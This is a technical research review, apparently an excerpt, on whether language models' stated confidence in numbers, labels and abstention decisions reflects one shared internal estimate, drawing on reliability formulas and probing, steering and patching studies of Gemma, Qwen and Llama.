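An explanation can also use more than one internal quantity. Suppose a model has two activations, each either −1 or 1. Its numerical confidence is 70 plus 20 times the first activation, and its confidence label, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 3 plus the second.

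| Answer | First activation | Second activation | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 50 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 90 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 4 |

The number and the label have a correlation of 0. Yet a probe on the first activation predicts the number perfectly, and a probe on the second predicts the label perfectly. The two activations together fully explain both reports, while no single value can explain more than half of the two reports on average.

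Real models have thousands of activations, and a probe usually reads a weighted sum of them, with the weights defining a direction. If the activations are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between two readings is the cosine of the angle between their directions. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees, and one of 0.126 to about 83 degrees.

Two different probes could predict the number and the label with an R² of 0.90 each, even though the reports correlate at 0.126. *Trimodal Race Model Inequalities in Multisensory Integration* gives the range of values that a third correlation can take when the other two are known. By that formula, if a single reading predicted both reports this well, they would have to correlate at 0.80 or more. Low agreement between framings therefore rules out a strong explanation of both reports from one direction, but not from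 the activations as a whole.

A single quantity can explain more than *r* suggests when a framing turns it into a yes-or-no choice. For the perfect reporter that answered half the questions, confidence and choices correlated at only 0.80, even though the threshold rule explains every choice. *Directional nature of the product–moment correlation coefficient and some consequences* proposes dividing the observed correlation by the highest one that the observed values allow. With a maximum of 0.80, an observed 0.40 would count as 0.50. The correction can't make Qwen2.5's negative correlation between number and decision positive, because it divides by a positive number.

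### Averaging over framings

A researcher who wants to study the shared component can average the reports from several framings, so that unrelated remainders partly cancel out. If *k* equally good framings correlate with each other at *r*, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. According to *Typology of Deflation-Corrected Estimators of Reliability*, it goes back to Brown's unpublished doctoral thesis and assumes strictly parallel tests, which have the same true scores and equal variances.

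The table compares this reliability, which limits how much of the *average* report can be explained, with the eigenvalue limit on how much of the *separate* reports one number can explain.

| Framings | Ceiling for the average, *r* = 0.126 | Ceiling for the average, *r* = 0.86 | Eigenvalue limit, *r* = 0.126 | Eigenvalue limit, *r* = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
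| 10 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 28 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 28 framings when the correlation between framings is 0.126, and one when it is 0.86. The eigenvalue limit falls towards *r* as the number of framings grows, because a single number can account for much of two remainders but not of 28. With many framings, the ceiling of *r* therefore depends little on assumptions about the remainders, as long as the framings still correlate equally.

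*What Will Post-Training Fix?* gives an example of how much averaging can help. The part of the gains shared across training runs made up only 28% to 36% of the variance in a single run. For the average over independent runs, the paper puts the highest possible correlation at 0.89 to 0.90, an R² of about 0.80.

However, averaging changes what the researcher is explaining. A probe that accounts for 59% of the average over ten framings may account for less than 13% of the number a user gets from one prompt. Because the probe captures the component the framings share, it would be misleading to claim that it explains the model's reports.

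Averaging also helps only if the framings share a component. If they are uncorrelated, the formula gives zero for any number of framings. The average over ten such framings could still look stable, because repeating the same ten prompts without randomness would reproduce it exactly, but the average over ten new framings would be uncorrelated with it.

Adding a format that correlates weakly with the others can make the average less reliable. For the Qwen2.5 models, the formula gives the average of labels and decisions a reliability of 0.40. Adding the number lowers the mean correlation between formats from 0.247 to 0.101 and the reliability of the average to 0.25. The formula is only approximate here because the formats are not equally good, but the example illustrates why researchers should look at the separate correlations before averaging.

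### When the errors are systematic

Classical test theory, which these formulas come from, treats a score as a true value plus random error. But language models also make errors that repeat. For example, a model might overstate its confidence in answers about famous people under every framing, and the formulas would count that error as part of the true value.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability coefficient can fail to reveal a judge's errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short science answers contained each of ten listed points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so knew the correct verdicts. On the 180 answers with usable replies, Haiku got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a common reliability coefficient for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors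 would have scored almost the same as Haiku.

The near-match is partly a coincidence. When Zhu distributed errors randomly at the same rates as Haiku's, the coefficient fell to 0.470 on average. Haiku's actual errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised the coefficient again. The study has only one judge and 13 usable questions, but no coefficient based on one judge and one prompt can separate repeated errors from real differences between the answers.

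Comparing framings avoids part of this problem because the prompt varies, but errors common to all framings remain. Suppose 40% of the variance in reports comes from an estimate of whether the answer is right, 30% from an unrelated tendency to overrate famous subjects, and 30% from everything else. If two framings share only the first two sources, their reports correlate at 0.70. An explanation that includes both sources can reach an R² of 0.70, but one that uses only the estimate of correctness can't exceed 0.40.

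The ceiling therefore still holds despite the objection. Systematic errors that framings share make it too high for explaining the reports by what the model knows, and only errors that push framings in opposite directions make it too low. The objection does show, however, that a high correlation doesn't establish that the reports measure knowledge. Lin makes the same point about psychological tests for language models. Good reliability statistics don't establish what a score refers to in the model, and researchers who assume that they do risk studying "measurement phantoms".

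The ceiling also depends on the choice of questions. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate had a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed from one another. Cross-framing correlations also fall when the answers vary less in confidence, as in the earlier saturation example. A researcher therefore can't apply a ceiling from a mix of easy and hard questions to uniformly hard ones, even for the same model and prompts.

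Repeating one prompt would not reveal differences between prompts. In Zhu's pilot, a judge gave each of 20 answers the same score on two runs, which produces a perfect agreement coefficient however bad the judge is. Zhu proposes keeping the answers fixed and varying the wording of the judge's instructions, but has tested this only in simulation. With 210 answers, three wordings and a simulated judge with no randomness, the coefficient averaged 0.865, but its 5th and 95th percentiles across simulated studies were 0.667 and 0.988. The coefficient measures absolute agreement, which correlations do not, but a correlation matrix from three framings is also imprecise because it contains only three correlations, however many questions the study includes. A ceiling on how much can be explained, calculated from those correlations, describes the three prompts much better than it predicts the result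 for a fourth.

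## What have studies of model internals explained, and does it hold across prompts?

Three studies from 2026 looked inside open models for the source of their stated confidence. One found a token at which the model seems to store its confidence, another a small set of components that push the reported number up, and the third a direction in the activations that moves the number up or down. Each did most of its work with one way of asking. Four different things could carry over to another prompt:

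- the location, meaning the tokens and layers that matter for the report
- the components, meaning the particular parts of the network that do the work
- a direction, meaning that a probe or steering vector built under one prompt still has an effect under the other
- item-by-item predictions, meaning that a probe trained on one prompt's reports predicts which answers get high or low confidence under the other.

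Only item-by-item predictions of confidence bear directly on the correlation between prompts. A direction in the model's activations can raise average confidence under both prompts without predicting which answers get the highest confidence under either one.

### Where Gemma keeps its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or assesses its answer while processing it and retrieves the result later. They did most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. Gemma first answered each question. In a new prompt, they then showed it the question and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

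A language model computes activations at every token of a prompt, using information from that token and earlier ones but never from later ones. The line break directly after the answer is a good place to look because the request for confidence comes later and can't affect the activations there. If those activations control the label, Gemma must have assessed the answer before reaching the request. The colon at the end of the prompt is also important because Gemma produces the label there.

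The first test was steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Kumaran and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for 25 answers with the highest confidence and the average for 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

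Patching tests whether the activations at a single token in a single layer hold enough information to restore a confidence report. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so that Gemma could no longer identify the answer, and its stated confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. In layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none (−1.4%). In the reverse test, they kept the answer and replaced only the line break's activations with an average, which partly disrupted the reports.

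The activations at the line break might represent the content of the answer rather than an assessment of it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues copied them from one trial into another with a different question and answer. Confidence fell when a confident answer received activations from a doubtful one, and rose in the reverse case. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar confidence. This is the most convincing of the experiments because the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, and the main systematic difference was the confidence of the trial that supplied the activations.

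Attention carries information from one token to another, and the last test blocked it between chosen tokens to trace the information's route. With a very short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon's attention to the line break changed up to about 21% of the reports. Blocking its attention to an irrelevant token changed about 10%, as did blocking its attention to the question and answer. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to go from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

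This is good evidence that Gemma assesses its answer before anyone asks it to, and that the line break stores part of the assessment. It doesn't show that the assessment is stored only there. With the label prompt, blocking every token from reading the last token of the answer changed 50% of the labels. Leaving open only the route through the line break reduced this to 20%. When the researchers blocked the whole answer, 70% of the labels changed, and 40% still changed with the line-break route open. They call the stored confidence the dominant route, but not the only one.

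### How much the stored activations predict

Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes to predict the reports, using 3,000 trials and treating each label as the midpoint of its probability range. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance. The activations at the line break explained another 38% at the best layer.

Elsewhere in the paper, the activations at the same token have an R² of about 0.75. Part of the gap comes from what the two figures count. The 0.38 is only what the activations add to token probabilities:

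0.38 = R² of activations and token probabilities together − 0.10

The combined R² was therefore 0.48. The activations' total of 0.75 includes anything they share with token probabilities. Removing the shared part could lower it by at most 0.10, to 0.65, still far above 0.38.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the researchers fitted the probes. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that a probe doesn't learn chance patterns in its training data. They fixed the penalty at 1.0 for the 38% and tuned it for the 0.75. Gemma has 5,376 activations at each token and each probe had only 2,400 training trials, so too weak a penalty could easily lower the R² on new trials. The paper doesn't discuss the difference, but the 38% probably underestimates what the activations add.

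Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The probe results support the weaker claim that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities. The variation that token probabilities don't explain could come from anything else that affects stated confidence, such as how familiar the question's subject is. A high R² also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe picks up. Probes predicted confidence well from the token after the line break, even though steering and patching had no effect there.

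The paper contains one correlation between Gemma's confidence reports under two framings, but presents it as a sign of stability across repeated presentations. The first prompt asked Gemma to answer each question and give a confidence label, with the instructions before the question. The later prompt supplied the answer and put the instructions after it. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.63. Both prompts used the same ten labels, yet moving the instructions and separating the answer from the rating still left substantial disagreement.

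If the two prompts are equally good measures, 0.63 is also the highest R² that an explanation using only what they share can reach. The probe's R² on the second prompt is 0.75, so at least 12 percentage points of the variance it explains would be specific to that prompt. The second prompt may instead be the better measure, which is plausible because it asks about a fixed answer, but a single correlation can't show which is the case.

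### The same place under other prompts

The main prompt check replaced the ten labels with a number from 0 to 100, and the effects appeared in the same location. Steering, patching, overwriting and swapping again affected Gemma's reports when applied at the line break but not at the next token, and the effects at the line break again appeared in earlier layers than those at the final colon.

The direct route appeared with only one of the two prompts. Blocking the colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of the reports with the 0-to-9 prompt, but had no effect with the label prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travelled indirectly with the label prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon that could have passed it on. Consistent with this, blocking all later tokens from reading the line break changed 20% of the labels.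 The explanation is reasonable, but it means that the two prompts share the place where the information is stored and may not share the path from there to the report.

As printed in the paper, the label prompt, the 0-to-100 prompt and the 0-to-9 prompt are identical up to and including the line break. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so for the same question and answer, the line break has the same activations under all three prompts, apart from rounding. This makes it less surprising that the same token matters for both labels and numbers. The experiments show that Gemma uses those activations for both kinds of report, but they can't show that it uses them in the same way. If Gemma ranks the answers differently when asked for a number, the difference must arise after the request begins.

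The same location also recurred in other models and on other questions, with some exceptions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same interventions worked with the label prompt, though steering had a weaker effect. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain". Patching and swapping activations at the line break affected its reports, but overwriting them did not, so the line break can influence Magistral's report but isn't necessary for it. Probes found confidence information spread along the reasoning, mostly near the end, and the model could presumably use that instead.

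The researchers kept the wording fixed within each format and note that they didn't test paraphrases. They also don't report the correlation between Gemma's labels and its numbers. The two had similar AUROCs (0.71 and 0.73), but that doesn't show that they agree on individual answers.

### A circuit for high confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the network components that make models report high confidence in wrong answers. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from three datasets, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

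A written number is an awkward target for this kind of analysis, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The researchers used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Their measure is

average logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

and a higher value means a stronger preference for high numbers. When they changed the answer in the prompt, the change in this measure correlated with the change in the reported number at 0.815 for Qwen and 0.734 for Llama.

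The measure is much better at separating high confidence from low than at ranking high reports. It uses only the first token of each number, and Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time, so for Qwen it compares the digits 7, 8 and 9 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 and can't distinguish 90 from 99. In Ghosh and colleagues' audit of the same model family, nearly nine in ten numerical reports were 90 or higher. The measure would miss most of the differences between reports like those.

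To find the components, Zhao and colleagues replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and left everything else the same. They kept only the cases in which this sharply lowered the preference for high numbers. For every connection between components, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two prompts by how strongly the measure responded to small changes in that signal. Connections with a large product probably contribute to the inflated confidence, and together they are called a circuit.

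The circuit is small. In Qwen, the top 3,000 connections are less than 0.6% of the roughly 528,000 in this analysis. Removing the top 3,000 connections from either model eliminated 74% to 79% of the measure in tests on two datasets. In Qwen, the most important components were nearly all MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, in the last third of the network. In Llama, the most important component was an attention head, which moves information between tokens.

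A high score doesn't prove that a component has an effect by itself, so the researchers also replaced the activations of the top ten components one at a time. Several early MLP blocks in Llama had no effect alone. In Qwen, the ten separate effects added up to about 20.3, but replacing all ten together lowered the measure by only 8.5. The components overlap in what they do, so their separate effects can't be treated as shares of the explanation.

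Steering these components made the models much better calibrated. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. However, calibration error can fall without any change in how a model ranks its answers by confidence. Platt scaling, a standard method that uses a single curve to convert the confidence a model has already stated into probabilities, reduced Llama's error to 0.008 on a held-out half of the same questions. Zhao and colleagues don't report discrimination separately, so the steering results are evidence more about the overall level of confidence than about how it ranks answers.

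In the cases the researchers selected, the circuit responded to whether the answer was the one Qwen had given, regardless of whether it was right. On PopQA, replacing Qwen's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the confidence measure by 8.50. Replacing it with a different, plausible wrong answer lowered the measure by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length lowered it by 8.68. The top ten components were largely the same each time.

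### Three other wordings

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen and PopQA with three other confidence requests. The table shows the average change in the measure after replacing the wrong answer with the correct one, and how many of the original top components reappeared.

| Confidence request | Average change | Top five shared | Top ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | −7.07 | 5 | 10 |
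| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | −10.63 | 4 | 8 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | −3.75 | 3 | 7 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | −3.35 | 4 | 6 |

They take the overlap as a sign that the circuit belongs to the model and not to one template. But it may mean only that Qwen uses its late MLP blocks for every wording. Six to eight out of ten is far more than chance would give if all 612 of Qwen's attention heads and MLP blocks were equally likely to appear. However, eight of the original ten are MLP blocks from the last twelve layers, and ten blocks picked at random from the twelve in those layers would share 6.7 components with the original on average.

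The researchers also ran the same search for the components that retrieve the factual answer. They report an overlap of 0.18 with the confidence components, or three of the top ten. The components used for different confidence requests thus have more in common with each other than with those used to answer the question. But when the researchers searched the cases they had first set aside, in which the correct answer *raised* confidence, they found none of the original ten. Choosing different answers while keeping the wording the same changed the components more than changing the wording did.

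The size of the effect varied more across wordings than the list of components did. It was about three times as large for the first of the new wordings as for the last. Some of this may be variation between runs, since the original wording gave −7.07 here and −8.50 in the answer-replacement test, but that difference is small compared with the full range. The same components could influence the model's stated confidence to very different degrees under two wordings.

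These averages don't show whether the answers ranked in the same order under each wording, and the study doesn't correlate the reports between wordings. It also doesn't test labels, and the measure would need different tokens for them.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent their likelihood of being right in the same way as the confidence they state. They used the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem. Another asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it could solve the problem, without solving it. A third asked for both. The ratings are therefore about a future attempt, whereas the reports in the other two studies are about a particular answer.

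For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the solution prompt predicted how often the model solved a problem over 50 attempts, with an R² of up to 0.55 on new problems. A probe on the confidence prompt predicted the model's stated confidence with an R² of up to 0.85. In the model's activations, the direction that predicted accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicted stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

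Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings if the activations are correlated, so Miao and Ungar ran further checks with ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its R², but the most closely related combinations of the two sets correlated at up to 0.40. Accuracy and confidence are therefore mostly, but not entirely, separate in the activations.

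The relation between the confidence and accuracy directions changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar built the confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and built the accuracy direction the same way. With the confidence prompt, the cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.26, in layer 21. With the joint prompt, it fell as low as −0.63, in layer 15, so the direction of higher confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. Comparing different layers exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the joint prompt gave negative values in every layer.

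Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to solving the problem and rating confidence at the same time. Their procedure makes that explanation doubtful. They describe taking the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the joint prompt asks for the confidence rating before the solution. The change must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem or from the rest of the prompt's wording. This makes the result more relevant to framing, because a different request was enough to reverse the relation between confidence and accuracy.

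They also built steering vectors, which did transfer, though not between confidence prompts. To get high and low confidence for the same question, they added notes to the confidence prompt. One note told the model to assume it was probably wrong and to rate its confidence below 20 on most problems. Another encouraged it to trust its reasoning. They then averaged the difference in activations between high and low ratings over many questions.

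A vector built on competition mathematics shifted Llama's average confidence on general exam questions from 18.7 to between 3.6 and 76.2, depending on the vector's strength. Qwen's average on the same questions ranged only from about 58 to 69. Vectors from the base models also shifted confidence in the instruction-trained versions.

Such a vector captures the notes' general effect on confidence, because it is built by comparing ratings of the same question, which cancels out differences between questions. In terms of the earlier sum, it comes from the framing effect, the uniform shift that leaves the correlation between framings unchanged. The steering results are also all averages. They show that the vector controls how high the confidence ratings are, but they don't show whether it is related to which answers the model ranks highest.

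### What each study tested

| What could carry over between confidence prompts | Kumaran and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Miao and Ungar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, from labels to numbers | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Components | Not tested | Partly, over three other wordings in one model | Not tested |
| Direction | Not tested | Not tested | Tested between datasets and model versions only |
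| Item-by-item predictions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Filling the gap in the last row would have required no new method. All three studies collected a report for each answer or question, and two of them trained probes on those reports. These two could have tested their probes on reports from a second prompt.

### Why a shared location does not mean agreement

In the earlier invented example, two unrelated activations determined the number and the label. If Gemma worked that way and kept both activations at the line break, overwriting them or blocking access to them would disrupt both reports, and replacing them with activations from a suitable donor would shift both. All three experiments would show that both reports depend on the line break, even though the labels and numbers would have a correlation of 0.

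The choice of donors makes this easy to miss. The confident donors are answers with high labels in a swap experiment with labels, and answers with high numbers in one with numbers. These need not be the same answers. At Ghosh and colleagues' correlation of 0.126 between number and label, only about 54% of the answers in the top half by one report would also be in the top half by the other, compared with 50% by chance (again assuming normal distributions). Both experiments could therefore succeed with almost unrelated groups of donors.

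Shared components leave the same possibility open, because an MLP block writes thousands of values at once and so can contribute to two different rankings. None of these location or component tests can determine whether the stored confidence is one quantity or several.

Some evidence suggests that Gemma's labels and numbers are not interchangeable. In the later study of abstention, Kumaran collected both for the same answers and used them with token probability to predict whether a model would later withhold each answer. In Gemma 3 27B, the model in which the location recurred, the label contributed most of the information that the other measures lacked, while in GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B the number did. If labels and numbers ranked the answers identically, neither should add much to the other. Kumaran describes the three measures as partially correlated.

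Even a probe that is very accurate for one prompt may predict poorly for another. Kumaran and colleagues' probe has an R² of 0.75, so its predictions have a correlation of about 0.87 with the labels it was trained to predict. Those labels correlate at 0.63 with the ones Gemma gave when the instructions came first. Mathematically, these two correlations allow the probe's predictions to correlate with the instructions-first labels at anything from 0.16 to 0.93. At the high end, the predictions would reflect something that both prompts measure, but at the low end they would explain less than 3% of the variance in the instructions-first labels.

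Gemma would be a convenient model for testing where a probe falls in such a range, because its activations at the line break are the same for the label and number prompts. A researcher could collect both a label and a number for each answer, train one probe on the labels and another on the numbers, and test each probe on both kinds of report for new questions. If the label probe predicted the numbers nearly as well as the number probe did, the explanation would hold across the two formats. If it predicted only the labels, the formats would have little in common beyond the position where the probes read the activations.

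## Does disagreement mean that the model has no single inner confidence?

A model could form one estimate of how good its answer is and still give reports that disagree, because it may be bad at turning the estimate into a number or a label. It could also form several estimates, or none until someone asks. Three hypotheses cover these cases:

- One stored quantity: the model forms a single estimate when it answers, and every confidence request reads that estimate with some error.
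- Several stored quantities: the model forms more than one estimate, such as how strong the evidence for the answer is and how willing it is to stand by it. The framing determines which of them shapes the report.
- Built on request: the model stores no estimate. It works one out from the question, the answer and the wording of the request.

| | One stored quantity | Several stored quantities | Built on request |
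|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between framings | Positive for every pair, and near 1 after correcting for noise and ties | Can stay low after correction | Depends on how similar the requests are |
| Probe trained on one framing's reports | Also predicts the other framing's reports | Predicts only reports that use the same quantity | Before the request, predicts little beyond what the question and answer give away |
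| Changing the stored activations before the request | Shifts every format | Shifts some formats and not others | Shifts none, if the question and answer stay the same |

Correlations don't separate the hypotheses well. If the reading error is consistent for each prompt rather than random, reports of a single stored quantity can still correlate weakly, and repeating the prompts won't raise the correlation. Probe transfer would be more informative, but none of the studies below trains a probe on reports from one framing and tests it on reports from another. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interventions and from how well different confidence measures predict correctness and later behaviour.

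The storage experiments in Gemma are evidence against the third hypothesis in its pure form. The label that followed an answer changed when researchers altered the activations just after that answer, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

### Steering the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known case for an inner confidence. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

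GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. The probability from the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. When that probability was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain, and at about 0.77 it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The probability had roughly ten times as large an effect on abstention as question difficulty or topic. Some measure of confidence therefore carried over from the prompt without an option to abstain to the prompt with one, as a defender of a single inner confidence would expect.

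The researchers then made a steering vector from the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not, all answered correctly. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

This is a very large effect, but it is less clear that the vector represents confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by a margin, the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the option to abstain (option 5). The vector may therefore partly encode a reluctance to pick option 5. Their analysis of how the steering works has the same problem. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, measured as the change in this margin. But the supposed cause is then nearly the same as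 the outcome, because Gemma always picked its most probable option and so abstained when the margin was negative.

The experiment also didn't ask for a number or a label while steering, so it doesn't show that one intervention shifts every format.

In another part of the study, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The abstention rates could mean that there is no stable confidence behind Gemma's decisions, but they could also mean that the paraphrases changed how well Gemma followed the instruction without changing its confidence.

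The same study weakens the case for a single quantity. Labels and token probability correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention even when the statistical model already included the other. Activations just before Gemma's answer predicted the labels with an R² of 0.39 and token probability with an R² of 0.58. They explained much more of each measure than the other measure could (an extra 0.27 for labels and 0.45 for token probability). Predicting both measures from the same activations doesn't make them one quantity, as the earlier example with two activations showed. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are incomplete readings of a richer internal state, with one part tied to producing the answer and another to evaluating it.

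### Information that the report leaves out

Another argument for an inner confidence is that models' activations often separate right from wrong answers much better than their reports do. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, and its reports had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. Linear probes trained to predict correctness from its activations had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token. Cacioli also cites earlier probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

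Someone who thinks the model has a single inner confidence could argue that its estimate is decent but it reports it badly. Cacioli tried to fix the reporting by fine-tuning. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the target confidence for each question depended on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered version kept only questions whose most common answer was correct. This removed nearly all the low targets, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. A second attempt, which was not preregistered, used all the questions and reached 0.774 on new ones. With the same targets randomly shuffled, the AUROC was 0.501.

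So Gemma could learn to report something useful about its own correctness. It may not have had an estimate before fine-tuning, though, because fine-tuning can teach a model to compute one. The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

The targets require an answer key because they count correct samples, although Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own samples and not from an outside source of correct answers. The study's AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples also depends on an answer key, so we can learn little from it about agreement among samples.

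Probes trained on correctness also need an answer key, and they may learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Ghosh and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut in their Qwen2.5 probes, which predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, by comparing each probe with a classifier given only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where the probes became informative, 12 of 24 failed to beat this classifier, including 9 of 11 on factual questions. At their best layers, all 24 beat it. The early signal may therefore reflect only the question's topic, but that explanation is less likely for the later signal.

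### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran's June 2026 study asked what the reports track. Eight models answered questions, rated their confidence and later decided whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for predicting the later decision − AUROC for predicting correctness.

The average gap for confidence reports was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format. The table gives medians over models and datasets. The first two columns cover four models that answered without reasoning. They show results with and without a warning in the abstention prompt that it is better to be safe than sorry. The last column covers four models that reasoned before answering.

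| Confidence measure | With warning | Without warning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Number | 0.20 | 0.20 | Not collected |
| Token probability | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on one dataset from 72% to 35% but barely changed the gaps, so the result is robust. Its meaning is less clear. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict its own decisions perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. This produces a gap even if the confidence is a genuine estimate of correctness.

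Kumaran recognises this and adds a stricter test. In the models without reasoning, token probability predicted correctness better than the confidence labels did. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each label that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing the part of token probability that the labels could predict. That remainder predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

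A single quantity behind token probability, labels and decisions cannot easily explain this pattern. Two noisy readings of the same estimate should each add some information about correctness, but the labels added almost none. The model seems to have at least two quantities, one closer to the evidence for the answer and one closer to its readiness to commit to that answer.

But the finding is compatible with a narrower version of the first hypothesis, in which labels, numbers and decisions all come from one stored estimate that is often wrong. Kumaran calls this estimate commit-readiness, but a defender of the hypothesis could just as well call it confidence, since people can be confident of false things. Evidence that reports track commitment more than truth tells us how accurate the inner estimate is, but it doesn't show that different framings draw on different estimates.

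A better test of the narrower version is whether labels and numbers rank the same answers in a similar order. Kumaran reports Spearman correlations between the two for four models much larger than those in the Qwen2.5 audit. The answers were fixed, and the two datasets were multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.03 |
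| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Most of these are well above the audit's 0.126 but far below the 0.84 to 0.88 for two wordings of a numerical request. Larger models are more consistent across formats, but changing the format still reduces agreement a lot. Saturation explains the 0.09, because 98.6% of Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100. Random sampling doesn't explain the rest, since the models always gave their most probable reply. If both formats draw on one estimate, the error in reading it must come mostly from the formats.

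The correlations are consistent with one shared estimate. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, labels correlated with numbers at 0.51 and with token probability at 0.33, and numbers correlated with token probability at 0.51. From these, the method of triads gives reliabilities of 0.79 for the number and 0.33 for each of the other two. The other three models' reliabilities on SimpleQA also fall in the possible range, between 0 and 1. This is fair evidence to cite for a single inner confidence, but three positive correlations pass the test easily. The calculation also ignores correctness, which a single estimate had trouble explaining.

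### Inside Gemma before the decision

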